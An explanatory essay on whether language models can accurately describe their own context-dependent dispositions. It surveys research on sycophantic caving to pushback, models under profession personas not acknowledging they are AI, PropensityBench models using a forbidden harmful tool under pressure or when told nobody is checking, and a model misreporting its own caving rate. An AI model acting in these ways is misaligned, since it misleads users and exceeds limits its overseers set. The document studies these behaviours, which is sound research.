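# When a language model's behaviour depends on context: what counts as an accurate self-description, and how to train one

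## What does it mean for a language model to have a disposition?

A large language model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, is a computer program that continues text. Users sometimes ask a model about itself, for example whether it makes things up or changes its answer when somebody objects. The reply is a *self-report*, a statement by a model about its own behaviour. Researchers have begun to test how accurate self-reports are and to train models to give better ones. This is difficult even before training starts, because a model's behaviour depends on the situation, and a sentence that describes it well in one conversation may describe it badly in the next.

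### How developers make a model

Training has two main stages. In *pretraining*, developers feed the model a very large amount of text and adjust its parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, so that it gets better at predicting what comes next. The result is a *base model*, which will continue any kind of text, such as a recipe, a legal brief or an argument on a web forum. Continuing a story well requires some understanding of its characters. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) give the example of a man whose former colleague asks him for a recommendation for a job he wants himself. The base model has to produce what such a man would plausibly do. They call the characters that a model can simulate in this way *personas*.

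*Post-training* turns the base model into an assistant. Developers lay out the input as a dialogue between a user and an "Assistant", and the model completes the Assistant's turn. In supervised fine-tuning, they show the model example replies and adjust its parameters to make similar replies more likely. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own replies, each reply gets a score (the reward), and developers adjust the parameters to make high-scoring replies more likely. The score may come from human preferences or, for mathematics and code, from an automatic check. Marks and colleagues propose that post-training mostly refines one persona, the Assistant, out of the many that pretraining made available, though they say they are unsure how complete this account is.

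Post-training can also introduce unwanted habits, such as *sycophancy*, agreement with the user at the expense of accuracy. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) gave multiple-choice questions to 13 saved versions of openly available models, from base model to public release. They replied to each answer with "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", which contains no argument and names no alternative. They then grouped the correct answers by how strongly the model had initially favoured them. The three base models that they could measure abandoned a fifth or less of their correct answers in nearly every group. The released models abandoned more than half of the correct answers they had favoured only weakly, and between 6% and 52% of those they had favoured most strongly.

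The training recipe mattered a good deal. In one model family, the version fresh from supervised fine-tuning gave way most, and later training reduced the tendency. In another, the tendency grew at every stage. The main tests used small models and looked only at which answer letter the model chose, and Yao and colleagues cite other work in which small base models dropped their answers about half the time. It seems safe to say that post-training can strengthen or weaken the tendency, but it is not settled that the tendency always starts there.

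### Why one prompt can get two answers

A model writes its reply one *token* (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a score $z_i$ for every token $i$ in its vocabulary, and a standard formula turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

The software then draws a token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the step, which is called *sampling*. Whoever runs the model can choose the *temperature*, $T$. At $T=1$, the draw follows the model's own probabilities. As $T$ approaches 0, the probability of drawing the most likely token approaches 1.

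In one question from *Check My Work?* (2025), a study of how models respond to students' suggestions, the correct option was B, and the model gave it a probability of 63.7%. If a hundred students typed this question in the same words at temperature 1, about 64 would read B and about 36 would read something else. At temperature 0, all of them would read B, and none could tell how likely the other options had been. When the student in the study mentioned a wrong option, the model gave that option a higher probability.

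This complicates any test of how a model responds to pushback. If a model's second answer were simply a fresh draw, the model above would abandon B about 36% of the time even without an objection. A careful test therefore needs a comparison in which the user says something neutral, such as "Please give your final answer," which is one of Yao and colleagues' follow-up messages.

### System prompts and personas

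Before a user types anything, the model has usually received a block of text, called the *system prompt*, from the company that runs the product. Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, says on its help page *System prompts* that every conversation in Claude's web, desktop and phone apps begins with one. It supplies up-to-date information and encourages certain behaviours, such as discussing topics factually. Anthropic's developer guide lists role, personality and tone among the things a system prompt can set. In one of its published prompts, Anthropic asks for a natural, warm and empathetic tone in casual or emotional conversations.

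Training gives a model a default persona. A system prompt can modify or replace it, and so can a user during a conversation ("answer as a stern examiner"). Both change the model's *context* while its parameters stay the same. The context is everything the model receives before it answers: system prompt, persona, earlier turns, tools and the request itself.

Users see little of this. Anthropic changes its system prompts from time to time, publishes only one of the versions in use for its current models, and does not apply the updates to the API that other companies use to build on Claude. Two people may therefore be using the same parameters in rather different contexts without knowing that the contexts differ.

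### Dispositions and how to measure them

A *disposition* is a tendency to act in a certain way in certain circumstances, whether or not those circumstances arise. Sugar, for example, is soluble even when it is dry. A language model has dispositions in the same sense. Saying that a model gives in to pushback means that its replies would tend to move toward the user's view if the user objected, which can be true even if no user has objected. "Gives in" here describes only a pattern in the model's output, not what, if anything, the model experiences.

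Because of sampling, the tendency is a matter of probability. Researchers measure it as a *behaviour rate*, the share of sampled responses in a condition that show the behaviour, where a *condition* is one kind of situation. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, use a multiple-choice test that covers many school and university subjects and treat each subject as a condition. For a condition $c$, their rate for pushback comes to

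$$r_c = \frac{\text{correct first answers that the model drops after an objection}}{\text{correct first answers that meet an objection}}$$

The restriction to correct answers matters because a model that changes its answer after an objection may be correcting a mistake. *Room to Reconsider* (2026) reports that when models can reason at length, such self-correction becomes a larger effect than caving. A count of all changed answers would include both.

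Any measured rate is an estimate. If the true rate is 30% and testers run 100 independent conversations, the standard error is $\sqrt{0.3 \times 0.7/100}$, about 4.6 percentage points, so a result between 21% and 39% would be unsurprising. With 10,000 conversations, that range narrows to about one point either side of 30%.

By contrast, an ordinary question of fact, such as "What is the capital of Australia?", has an answer that anyone can look up, and it stays the same whoever asks, in whatever tone. Some questions about a model are nearly as simple. In *Looking Inward*, for example, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) asked models whether their output to a particular prompt would be an odd or an even number, then checked each reply by running the same model on that prompt at temperature 0.

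"Do you give in to pushback?" is harder to answer. The answer isn't in any reference work, and a single run won't settle it, because the question doesn't specify the topic, the kind of objection, who is objecting, or the system prompt. Someone has to choose these conditions and run the conversations, and another person who chooses different conditions may get a different answer without either having made a mistake.

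### One model, three rates

Suppose testers ask a model many factual questions. Each time it answers correctly, the user objects, and the testers record whether the model abandons its answer. They do this in three conditions, with enough conversations in each that sampling error hardly matters.

| Condition | Share of correct answers abandoned |
|---|---|
| Plain question, then an objection | 5% |
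| The same, but the user claims expertise | 30% |
| The same as the plain condition, but the system prompt asks for warmth | 55% |

The numbers are made up, but each row has some basis in real measurements. In *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026), asking only "Are you sure?" changed 4–11% of answers. Models differ widely. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) reports rates of 0.8%, 10.7% and 38.6% for three models when the objection has no content. For the second row, *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers* (2026) reports more sycophancy when the prompt appeals to authority, whether or not the model's original answer was correct.

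The third row exaggerates the likely effect of asking for warmth. The rise from 5% to 55% is that large only to keep the arithmetic easy to follow. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2025), retraining five models to sound warmer raised error rates by about 7 percentage points on average, and by 11 points when users stated a false belief. Asking for warmth in a system prompt, tested on two models, had a weaker and less consistent effect, though errors still rose by as much as 14 points in one model and 12 in the other when users stated a false belief. These users stated the belief along with the question, before the model had answered, so the test differs from pushback.

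Now suppose a user asks this model whether it gives in to pushback, and take three replies it might produce.

"I stand by correct answers" is a fair description of the first row, where the model keeps its correct answer 95 times in 100, but in the third row the description is wrong more often than right.

"I sometimes give in" suits the second row, though it is strictly true in all three, since no rate is 0% or 100%. It would also be true of a model that abandoned one correct answer in a hundred and of one that abandoned ninety-nine, so it gives users little help in deciding whether to trust an answer.

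The self-description "I give in 30% of the time" is specific enough to check. It matches the second row exactly but is off by 25 points for each of the other two. (It is also the plain average of the three rates, which helps only if the three situations deserve equal weight.) It would make a user with an ordinary question too suspicious and a user of the warm version too trusting.

Each of the three sentences is based on a row of measurements, but whether any of them is correct depends on what a report about a disposition has to match.

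### Who relies on these statements

A model's own account of its behaviour matters mainly because hardly any users have the table. Suppose a pharmacist mentions her profession and disputes a dose that the model gave correctly, and the model backs down. If she had earlier read the model's statement "I stand by correct answers", she will naturally take this as a sign that she was right. But it is weak evidence, because this model abandons a correct answer three times in ten when someone who claims expertise objects.

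People who audit models for safety face the same problem on a larger scale. Tests cover a small fraction of the situations that a deployed model will meet, as Blandfort and Pawar point out, and long tasks that involve tools or several parties are expensive to build and hard to measure faithfully. A developer might instead ask the model what it would do in such settings, but its answer may be unreliable. In their worked example, Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta, put its own rate of caving at 0% for every subject, although its measured rate varied by subject.

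Binder and colleagues suggest that models able to introspect might be made to report their dispositions honestly. Developers can at least attempt this with post-training, since they can reward a self-report like any other reply. But they need a standard for deciding which self-reports to reward. When a model is asked for the capital of Australia, the scorer compares its reply with an answer key. For pushback, the closest thing to an answer key is a table with three different numbers in it. Each of the sentences above agrees with some part of that table, so it is unclear which of them, if any, training should reward.

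## How much does a model's behaviour change with prompt, persona and setting?

Measurements from 2025 and 2026 suggest that some behaviours of real models vary between settings at least as much as the invented pushback rates do. But a model's averages over many tasks can be steady enough to distinguish it from other models.

### Sixteen models, six system prompts

Diep (2025), in *Self-Transparency Failures in Expert-Persona LLMs*, tested whether 16 open-weight models acknowledge being an AI. Each model ran under six system prompts: four that gave it a human profession and two controls, one empty and one describing it as an AI assistant. Every conversation contained the same four questions, beginning with how the speaker had acquired its knowledge and expertise. Either a person or an AI could answer truthfully, and none of the questions asked directly whether the speaker was an AI.

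Diep ran each combination of model and system prompt 50 times, which gave 19,200 replies, and used another language model to label whether the tested model acknowledged being an AI in each reply. Diep also labelled 200 replies by hand, and 191 of those labels matched the other model's.

| System prompt | Replies that acknowledge being an AI |
|---|---|
| AI assistant | 99.9% |
| Empty | 99.8% |
| Financial advisor | 61.0% |
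| Small business owner | 35.7% |
| Classical musician | 27.3% |
| Neurosurgeon | 24.4% |

Models differed even more than professions did. Averaged over the four professions, the rate of acknowledging being an AI ran from 2.8% for the lowest model to 73.6% for DeepSeek-V3. Size explained little of this, since a model with 14 billion parameters reached 61.4% and one with 70 billion only 4.1%. The gap between financial advisor and neurosurgeon also varied by model, from 11 to 68 percentage points. Most of the models with small gaps had them only because they hardly ever acknowledged being an AI in either role.

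If a user had asked one of these models, with no system prompt, whether it is open about being an AI, "yes" would have been a very accurate answer for that setting. With the neurosurgeon prompt and the same parameters, that answer would on average have been wrong about three times in four.

A system prompt that assigns a profession also tells the model to play a part, so the lower rates may show only that the models follow instructions. Diep's design can't rule this out, and it leaves out closed models such as GPT-5 and Claude. Whatever the cause, anyone predicting what a model will write needs to know that the rate falls under such prompts.

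### Settings, pressure and the name of a tool

A persona can also show more clearly in some kinds of conversation than in others. Han, Kwon and Gratch (2026), in *Personality Expression Across Contexts*, gave agents a prompt that set one personality trait high or low, for example "energetic, sociable, talkative, and enthusiastic" for high extraversion. Each agent talked to another agent that had no personality prompt, in four settings: small talk, a dispute over a refund, a joint decision about which artworks to save from a fire, and a conversation with somebody in distress. Another language model rated the personality each prompted agent expressed. The high and low versions were easiest to tell apart in small talk and the joint decision. The difference was weaker or only partial in the dispute and the conversation about distress.

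The setting also affected some differences in word use between personas more than others. The extraverted agent's sentences were on average 3.4 words longer than the introverted agent's in small talk, but 1.5 words longer in the refund dispute. The agreeable agent used positive emotional words a little over twice as often as the disagreeable one in all four settings.

A trait that is less visible in one situation is not necessarily weaker there. The psychologist Gordon Allport argued in 1937 that one trait can produce different acts in different situations. *From Representations to Behaviors* (2026) applies his idea to language models and gives the example of agreeableness, which may appear as reassurance in one situation and as compromise in another. Anyone who counts only reassurance will wrongly conclude that agreeableness is absent from the second situation.

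*PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) tested safety-related behaviour by giving models a task and two tools (programs that a model can run). The instructions forbade one tool and described the harm it would do. The permitted tool always returned an error, and the model received up to twelve messages that put it under increasing pressure, for example with tighter deadlines, falling budgets, threats to replace it or, in one variant, assurances that nobody was checking. A model failed a scenario if it used the forbidden tool at any point.

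Without pressure messages, OpenAI's o3 used the forbidden tool in about 2.2% of scenarios. At the highest pressure, the average rate across all tested models was 46.9%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's was 79.0%. Changing the forbidden tool's name from one that suggested harm to one that sounded harmless raised o4-mini's rate from 15.8% to 59.3%, even though the tool's function and the warnings about it stayed the same.

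I think the comparison of names is the cleaner result, because runs under the two names had the same maximum length, while runs with pressure lasted much longer than those without. A run without pressure allowed at most 12 turns and a full run up to 156, and a single use of the forbidden tool was enough to count. A model with a constant 0.2% chance of using it at each turn would score about 2% in the short run and about 27% in the long one, even if pressure had no effect. The difference in length can't explain scores near 80% in a model that rarely misbehaves at the start, but it probably explains part of the rise.

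### Profiles that stay recognisable

Song, Yang and colleagues (2026) found in *AGENTHABIT* that models still have general tendencies worth describing. The researchers ran 18 models three times each on 86 everyday tasks, with another language model playing the user. They then labelled each run on 23 aspects of behaviour, such as whether the agent asks the user questions before its initial answer, afterwards, both, or not at all. A model's profile is the share of its runs that received each label.

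To test whether these profiles depended on the choice of tasks, they built a model's profile from a random subset of the tasks and looked for the closest match among all 18 models' profiles on the remaining tasks. With a tenth of the tasks, about nine, the closest match was the same model 80% of the time, compared with roughly 6% by chance. With half of the tasks, it was the same model 90% of the time. Nearly all the mismatches were between models in the same family, such as two Qwen models.

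Some of these habits were also hard to change deliberately. Song and colleagues prompted Gemma 4 12B, a small open model from Google, to adopt its least frequent behaviour on each aspect in turn. The average rate of the requested behaviour rose from 3.3% to 21.5%. Heavy use of decorative symbols rose from 3.2% to 96.5%, but the requested way of handling missing information stayed at 1.6%. After the same model was trained on runs by Claude Opus 5, its profile was still about as far from Opus's as before.

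These results have limits that matter here. All the agents shared one system prompt and dealt with the same kind of simulated user, so the profiles are stable across tasks, which leaves open how they would fare across personas. Also, to match correctly, a model only has to resemble itself more than it resembles the other 17, and its rates could shift by several points without spoiling the match. (Song and colleagues also asked models to describe their own habits, with much less success.)

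### An old argument about people

Psychologists have asked the same question about people. Walter Mischel's *Personality and Assessment* (1968) reviewed studies that had observed the same people in different situations. Behaviour in one situation only weakly predicted behaviour in another, with correlations seldom much above 0.3. Mischel doubted that broad traits were much use for predicting what someone would do in a particular case, and his critique started the person-situation debate.

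Seymour Epstein replied in 1979 that a single act is a poor measure of anyone, much as one question is a poor measure of what a student knows. He had volunteers keep daily records and found that one day predicted another badly, whereas averages over many days agreed closely. The arithmetic behind this is simple. Suppose that stable differences between people account for a share $\rho$ of the variation in single observations, and that the rest is independent from one observation to the next. Two averages of $n$ observations each will then correlate at

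$$r_n = \frac{n\rho}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

*Beyond Fixed Psychological Personas* (Harry, Ngong and colleagues, 2026) scored posts by 1,667 Reddit users on 26 psychological dimensions, using three posts per user from different communities. About 26% of the variation lay between users and 74% within them, which gives an estimate of $\rho = 0.26$. At that value, two posts by the same user would correlate at 0.26, two averages of ten posts at 0.78 and two averages of thirty at 0.91. The same people could therefore produce both Mischel's weak correlations and Epstein's strong ones.

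The 74% includes any scoring error, which may be considerable. When Harry and colleagues scored the same posts by two methods, the scores for a given dimension correlated at only 0.06 on average. They argue that noise would not produce such similar shares across 26 dimensions and two methods. I don't find this decisive, since large errors in every dimension would also give uniformly low values of $\rho$.

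In a 2001 study, William Fleeson had people report what they were doing and feeling several times a day. Nearly everyone covered a wide range, so a quiet person was sometimes as talkative as an outgoing one. But the distribution of each person's states, including its average, changed little from week to week. Fleeson proposed that a trait is this distribution. On this view, a quiet person's talkative moments are part of the trait, and a correct description of the trait has to allow for them.

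Mischel and Yuichi Shoda argued in 1995 that a person's behaviour varies across situations in a stable pattern. Two children may be equally aggressive on average, while one lashes out mainly when other children tease him and the other mainly when an adult warns him. If these patterns recur, they form what psychologists call each child's *if-then profile*, which describes what he tends to do in each situation.

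### Level, situation and noise

Harry and Feng (2026), in *Personas Are Not People*, draw on this work to write behaviour as the sum of three parts:

$$Y = \tau + s(X) + \varepsilon$$

Here $\tau$ is a stable level, $s(X)$ is the response to the situation $X$, and $\varepsilon$ is noise. The formula also applies to a behaviour that a language model either shows or doesn't. Let $Y$ be 1 if the model abandons a correct answer in a given conversation and 0 if it keeps it. Then $\tau$ is the rate at which the model abandons correct answers, averaged over situations, $s(X)$ is the rate in situation $X$ minus that average, and $\varepsilon$ is the remaining variation, which comes from sampling and from details of the conversation that $X$ doesn't specify.

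Suppose the three situations in the pushback example are equally common. The model's level is 0.30, and its responses to the situations are −0.25, 0 and +0.25. Their variance is $(0.25^2 + 0 + 0.25^2)/3$, about 0.042. Within a situation with rate $r$, noise has variance $r(1-r)$, which averages about 0.168 over the three. The total variance is 0.21, so the situation accounts for about a fifth of the variation between single conversations and noise for the rest.

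This is how individual acts can vary while averages stay steady. Even someone who knows which of the three situations applies often can't tell what the model will do in the next conversation. But over 1,000 conversations drawn at random from this mixture, the share of abandoned answers will nearly always be within three points of 30%. That average depends on the mixture. If the company that runs the model adds the request for warmth to every conversation, the average will settle near 55% and be just as steady. Song and colleagues kept the system prompt fixed and varied the tasks, while Diep kept the questions fixed and varied the system prompt, so their results don't conflict.

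Telling $s(X)$ apart from $\varepsilon$ takes a suitable design. In *Do LLMs Have Distinct and Consistent Personality?*, an older test, Lee, Lim and colleagues (2024) wrote five scenarios for each of 1,600 short personality descriptions and recorded whether a model's choice in each was typical of somebody high or low in the trait. For extraversion, the five choices split three to two in 53% of cases. This looks like sensitivity to the scenario, but five tosses of a fair coin split three to two 62.5% of the time, so the split alone can't show whether scenario or chance was responsible. (Over all 8,000 items, the models still had distinct profiles. GPT-4, for instance, came out as more agreeable than GPT-3.5.)

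A better design both repeats the same prompt and varies it. In *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (2026), each model answers one fixed version of a question under ten random seeds, which isolates noise. It then answers 30 differently worded versions at temperature 0, which isolates the effect of wording.

The size of each part also depends on what the researchers choose to vary. *Stable Personas* (2026) compared assigned personas of differing intensity, and the persona accounted for about 90% of the variation in personality scores and the choice of model for less than 3%. In *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026), the model accounted for 41% of the variation in originality, the prompt for 36%, particular pairings of model and prompt for 12%, and repeated runs of the same model on the same prompt for 11%. A study that assigns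 strongly contrasting personas will find that personas matter a great deal, so it makes little sense to ask how much of a model's behaviour is due to context without saying which contexts.

The level in the formula supports a general self-report, such as "I abandon about 30% of my correct answers when people object." This is useful for comparing models if readers know which mix of situations it averages over, but it may not be accurate for any particular user's situation.

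A model's response to a situation needs a conditional description, such as "If my instructions ask for warmth, I abandon correct answers more often than I keep them." Many models share some of these responses. All 16 of Diep's models acknowledged being an AI less often when assigned a profession than without one, so a model that reported only this drop would be describing something they all share. A self-report can add information by giving the size of the drop, which differs between models. Harry and Feng draw the same distinction for people, between the response to a situation that everyone shares and the part that is specific to one person.

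Noise limits how well any self-report can predict a model's behaviour. If the user claims expertise, the model's best prediction for the coming conversation is a 30% chance that it will give way. More information about the model wouldn't improve this prediction, but more information about the conversation could. A single conversation can't refute the report, because giving way and holding firm are both consistent with a 30% chance.

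### How far the comparison with people goes

Researchers disagree about whether language models vary in the way people do. Han and colleagues suggest that when a model expresses a prompted personality unevenly across tasks, it may be showing the same flexible adaptation that Fleeson described in people. Harry and colleagues, by contrast, call language models "state-blind", because the three models they tested gave almost the same reply whether the user's profile suggested panic or confidence. Harry and Feng likewise report that simulated people with a fixed persona behaved far more uniformly across situations than real people. Part of the disagreement comes from what each group varied. Han and colleagues changed the whole task, whereas Harry and colleagues changed only the description of the user, and a model can respond to the first kind of change but barely to the second.

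In *Beyond Static Personas*, Wei, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for an equivalent of Mischel and Shoda's patterns inside two small models. They identified the units that respond to personality prompts and found that different topics activated different sets of these units, while questions on the same topic produced similar activity. They interpret this as a human-like pattern of consistent responses to situations. It could also be that questions on the same topic lead to similar text, and similar text produces similar activity. An if-then profile in Mischel and Shoda's sense would need a pattern of behaviour that distinguishes one model from another and recurs when measured again.

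It is also unclear what in a language model corresponds to the person. A line in a system prompt can replace a model's persona, and nothing comparable happens to people. If the persona is the counterpart of the person, the level $\tau$ belongs to the persona, and a new system prompt introduces a new individual. If the parameters are the counterpart, the persona is part of the situation. The evidence is mixed. Assigned personas accounted for nearly all the variation in *Stable Personas*, but several of Gemma's habits barely changed when Song and colleagues asked for different behaviour.

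A more direct comparison found that a personal incentive made people more likely to break a rule and models less likely to. *GAIN* (Kawarada, Watanabe and Murakami, 2026) gave seven models and a panel of crowdworkers 1,200 business scenarios in which a company rule stood in the way of a business goal. Respondents could follow the rule, break it or refer the decision to a superior. People broke the rule in 10.9% of cases with no added pressure, and in 20.1% when doing so would bring them a bonus or a promotion. Under the same incentive, GPT-5, GPT-4.1 and gpt-oss broke it in between 0.6% and 4.0% of cases. Even Gemma 3 and Qwen-3, which broke rules freely without pressure, did so less often with the incentive.

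The bonus was imaginary for both groups, so the people might not act at work as they answered. Even so, if one of these models described itself by analogy with the human employees in its training text, it would wrongly report that a bonus makes it more likely to bend the rules.

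## What makes a report of a disposition correct?

In the pushback example, the model keeps 95% of its correct answers after a plain objection, 70% when the user claims expertise and 45% when the system prompt asks for warmth. It could report this with an unqualified sentence ("I stand by correct answers"), a frequency, a statement of conditions, or a prediction of one particular reply. These make different claims, so a scorer has to check them differently. The unqualified sentence is the hardest to check because its meaning is unclear. Philosophers have argued about such sentences since the 1920s, mostly using sugar, glass and electrical wires as examples.

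### The simple conditional analysis

On the simplest account, an object is disposed to do M in circumstances C if and only if it would do M if C came about. Sugar, for example, is soluble if it would dissolve in water. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) calls this the *simple conditional analysis* and lists Gilbert Ryle, Nelson Goodman and W. V. Quine among its supporters. On this account, "I stand by correct answers" is true if the model would keep a correct answer when a user objected.

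In 1994, C. B. Martin described a counterexample. A dead wire has no disposition to conduct electricity when a conductor touches it. Suppose a device attached to the wire, an *electro-fink*, detects an approaching conductor and makes the wire live before contact. The wire would then conduct if a conductor touched it, even though it is dead until the device acts. A device that works the other way round can switch off a live wire at the moment of contact. A *fink* is anything that adds or removes a disposition in the circumstances that would test it. A *mask* leaves the disposition in place and blocks its effect. A glass wrapped in packing material is still fragile, but it wouldn't break if somebody struck the parcel.

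Products built on language models can contain both. Suppose a company runs the warm version of the model with extra software that detects an objection and inserts an instruction to check the answer again before conceding. Like the electro-fink, this software acts only when the test occurs, and users may see an assistant that keeps its answer. Or suppose a filter compares the model's second reply with its first and blocks any retraction. The model still writes the retraction, but no user sees it. In both products the answer stands when a user objects, but testers who run the same model without the extra software find that it concedes 55% of the time.

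Some philosophers, among them Choi and Gundersen, respond by specifying the circumstances more fully. On their view, the wrapped glass is not disposed to break when struck, but it is disposed to break when struck without the packing. David Manley and Ryan Wasserman argue in *On linking dispositions and conditionals* (2008) that extra detail won't solve the problem. They imagine a sturdy concrete block with an "Achilles' heel", which would shatter if it fell onto one particular corner at exactly the right angle and force. A conditional describing that fall is true of the block, yet the block isn't fragile. In the same way, a model might keep its correct answers against every objection except one oddly worded sentence, and a tester who used that sentence would conclude that the model always gives way.

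### A suitable proportion of cases

Manley and Wasserman therefore link each disposition to many conditionals. An object is disposed to do M in circumstances C if and only if it would do M in a suitable proportion of *C-cases*, the specific ways C can come about. A glass is fragile because it would break in many of the ways it could fall, even if it would survive a few of them. The concrete block would break in only one of the ways it could fall. The account also allows for comparisons, which a single conditional can't because it is either true or false. The pushback model is more disposed to keep its answers under plain questioning than under the warm prompt because it keeps them in a greater proportion of cases.

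The word "would" is still hard to interpret when the outcome depends on chance, as it does whenever software samples a model's replies. Suppose two models each abandon 5% of their correct answers after a plain objection. The first always abandons its answers to the same 5% of questions and no others. The second has a 5% chance of abandoning any correct answer. If a case is a type of conversation, such as a particular question followed by a particular objection, the first model would keep its answer in 95% of cases. The second wouldn't definitely keep its answer in any case, because it might abandon its answer in any conversation. Read strictly, the account implies that the second model has no disposition to keep its answers.

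Vetter (2011), in *On Linking Dispositions and Which Conditionals?*, raises this problem with an object that has a 99% chance of breaking each time it falls. Such an object is surely fragile. She considers replacing "would" with "would probably", but that requires two cut-offs, one for how probable breaking has to be in each case and one for how many such cases there have to be. She prefers to make the cases so specific that each contains only one outcome, including the result of any chance event. For a language model, this means counting individual sampled conversations, as a behaviour rate already does. Both of the models above then keep their answers in 95% of cases. (The rate hides a difference that matters to users, since a fresh conversation would probably put right a chance lapse by the second model but would never help with the first.)

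Manley and Wasserman give no figure that a scorer could use, because they let the suitable proportion depend on the context in which someone speaks. Proportions of C-cases are also hard to define, since there are infinitely many ways to strike a glass and some deserve more weight than others. Testers can work with a finite list of conversations, but they still have to choose a reference class by deciding how much each kind of conversation should count. In the pushback example, the proportion is 70% if the three conditions count equally, and the philosophy does not settle whether 70% is enough to make "I stand by correct answers" accurate.

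### Why "I tend to" is hard to mark wrong

"I stand by correct answers" is a *habitual* sentence, like "John runs". It describes a pattern of behaviour without saying how often the behaviour occurs. Some philosophers explain dispositions with such sentences. Michael Fara rejected every conditional account in *Dispositions and Their Ascriptions* (2001) and proposed a "Habitual Account" instead. In *Dispositions and habituals* (2005), he observes that wood is disposed to burn when heated, although it won't burn in a vacuum chamber. The habitual "wood burns when heated" is true despite that exception, but the corresponding strict conditional is false.

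The same tolerance makes habituals hard to score. *Generics*, general claims about kinds of thing, have it too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Generic Generalizations* points out that "ravens are black" doesn't answer the question of how many ravens are black. People also don't judge generics by any fixed proportion. They accept "mosquitoes carry the West Nile virus", though according to Leslie's *Generics* fewer than 1% of mosquitoes carry it, and they reject "books are paperbacks", though more than 80% of books are.

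Tessler and Goodman (2016), in *The Language of Generalization*, offer a mathematical explanation. In their model, a general statement is true if a rate $p$ exceeds a threshold $\theta$, and the sentence itself doesn't specify the threshold. The listener has some prior belief $P(p)$ about the rate and treats every threshold as equally likely. For rates between 0 and 1, a rate of $p$ exceeds a fraction $p$ of the possible thresholds, so the listener's belief after hearing the sentence is

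$$P(p \mid \text{sentence}) = \frac{p\,P(p)}{E[p]}$$

where $E[p]$ is the average rate that the listener expected beforehand. (For habituals such as "John runs", Tessler and Goodman use the number of runs in a period of time. A behaviour rate is a share of occasions, so the scale from 0 to 1 is the natural one here.) Suppose a user has no idea how often the model keeps its correct answers and considers every rate equally likely. After hearing "I stand by correct answers", she should expect it to keep about two thirds of them, with a one in four chance that it keeps fewer than half.

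Tessler and Goodman also model the speaker, who compares making the statement with staying silent and prefers whichever makes the listener believe more strongly in the true rate. With the formula above, the speaker makes the statement when $p$ is greater than $E[p]$, that is, when the behaviour is more common than the listener expected. This explains why "robins lay eggs" sounds true and "robins are female" doesn't, though each applies to about half of all robins. In many kinds of animal no member lays eggs, so half is more than the listener expects. In nearly every kind about half are female, so the listener learns nothing from the second sentence.

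The same self-report can therefore be right for one listener and misleading for another, depending on what they expect of AI assistants. If a user expects assistants to keep half of their correct answers, "I stand by correct answers" is a good description of the model both in the plain condition, where it keeps 95%, and when she claims expertise, where it keeps 70%. If she expects them to keep 90%, it is a good description only in the plain condition.

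"I tend to stand by correct answers" sounds more careful but is little easier to score. Ten lapses don't refute it if there are enough successes. A scorer could read it as "more than half the time", which makes it false under the warm prompt, but 100 conversations are too few to distinguish a true rate of 45% from 50%. If a model learns to put "I tend to" before every claim about itself, it will seldom be provably wrong, but users will learn little from its claims.

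### Frequencies, conditions and single replies

A frequency report gives the number that the habitual leaves out. "I keep about 70% of my correct answers when people object" is right or wrong once someone has specified which conversations it covers. But an estimate can be close in more than one way. Suppose a model estimates that it abandons 35%, 60% and 85% of its correct answers in the three conditions, where the true rates are 5%, 30% and 55%. Its estimates have the right order and differences, so their correlation with the true rates is 1, but each is 30 points too high. Another model that answers 30% every time is off by only 17 points on average, but its answers don't show that the system prompt affects its behaviour.

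Blandfort and Pawar want to know whether a model can pick out its riskier conditions, so they use correlation as their main score and score a constant answer as zero. They report the average error and its direction separately. An auditor deciding where to test first can manage with a correct ranking of the conditions by risk, but a user deciding how far to trust an answer needs to know the level of risk.

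A conditional report might describe what the model does when its instructions ask for warmth. A scorer can compare that report with the measured rate in that condition. But conditions can also leave a report with no content, a problem philosophers have found in their own definitions. To deal with finks and masks, many define a glass's fragility as the disposition to break "other things being equal". Critics reply that if this phrase excludes every case in which the glass survives, the definition amounts to the claim that the glass would break unless it didn't.

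If the only sign of persuasion is that the model changed its answer, no conversation can show that the report "I stand by correct answers unless someone persuades me otherwise" is false. A condition is useful only if an outsider can recognise it before the reply arrives. A user knows whether she has claimed expertise, so she can apply a report about expertise. She usually can't see the system prompt, so a report about how the model behaves when the prompt asks for warmth is useful to auditors and the company that wrote the prompt, but hardly to her. Conditional reports can also mislead by leaving out conditions. "I usually keep a correct answer even when the user claims expertise" is true, but it omits the condition in which the model does worst.

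Testers can also ask a model to predict a single reply, for example "If this user objects, will you keep answer B?", and then run the conversation. At temperature 0, one run settles whether the prediction is right, as when Binder and colleagues asked whether an output would be odd or even. When replies vary at random, a prediction can be right by luck. A model that always answers "I will keep it" would be right 95%, 70% and 45% of the time in the three conditions without knowing how they differ. It is therefore better to ask for a probability and grade it with a proper scoring rule, which gives the best expected score for reporting the true probability.

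### Does the description help an outsider?

Researchers who train models to explain themselves mostly use a practical standard called *simulatability*. *Self-CTRL* (Pres, Ruis and colleagues, 2026) counts an explanation as useful if it helps an outsider, either a person or a computer program, predict what the model will do on related inputs. Researchers can therefore test a statement like "I stand by correct answers" by checking whether it improves an outsider's predictions, without first deciding what it means.

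Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, measure the improvement by *normalised simulatability gain*. If $A_{\text{with}}$ is the outsider's accuracy with the description and $A_{\text{without}}$ the accuracy without it, then

$$\text{gain} = \frac{A_{\text{with}} - A_{\text{without}}}{1 - A_{\text{without}}}$$

A gain of 1 means the description made every prediction correct, 0 means it didn't help, and a negative value means it made the predictions less accurate. We divide by $1 - A_{\text{without}}$ because an outsider who is already right 90% of the time has little room to improve.

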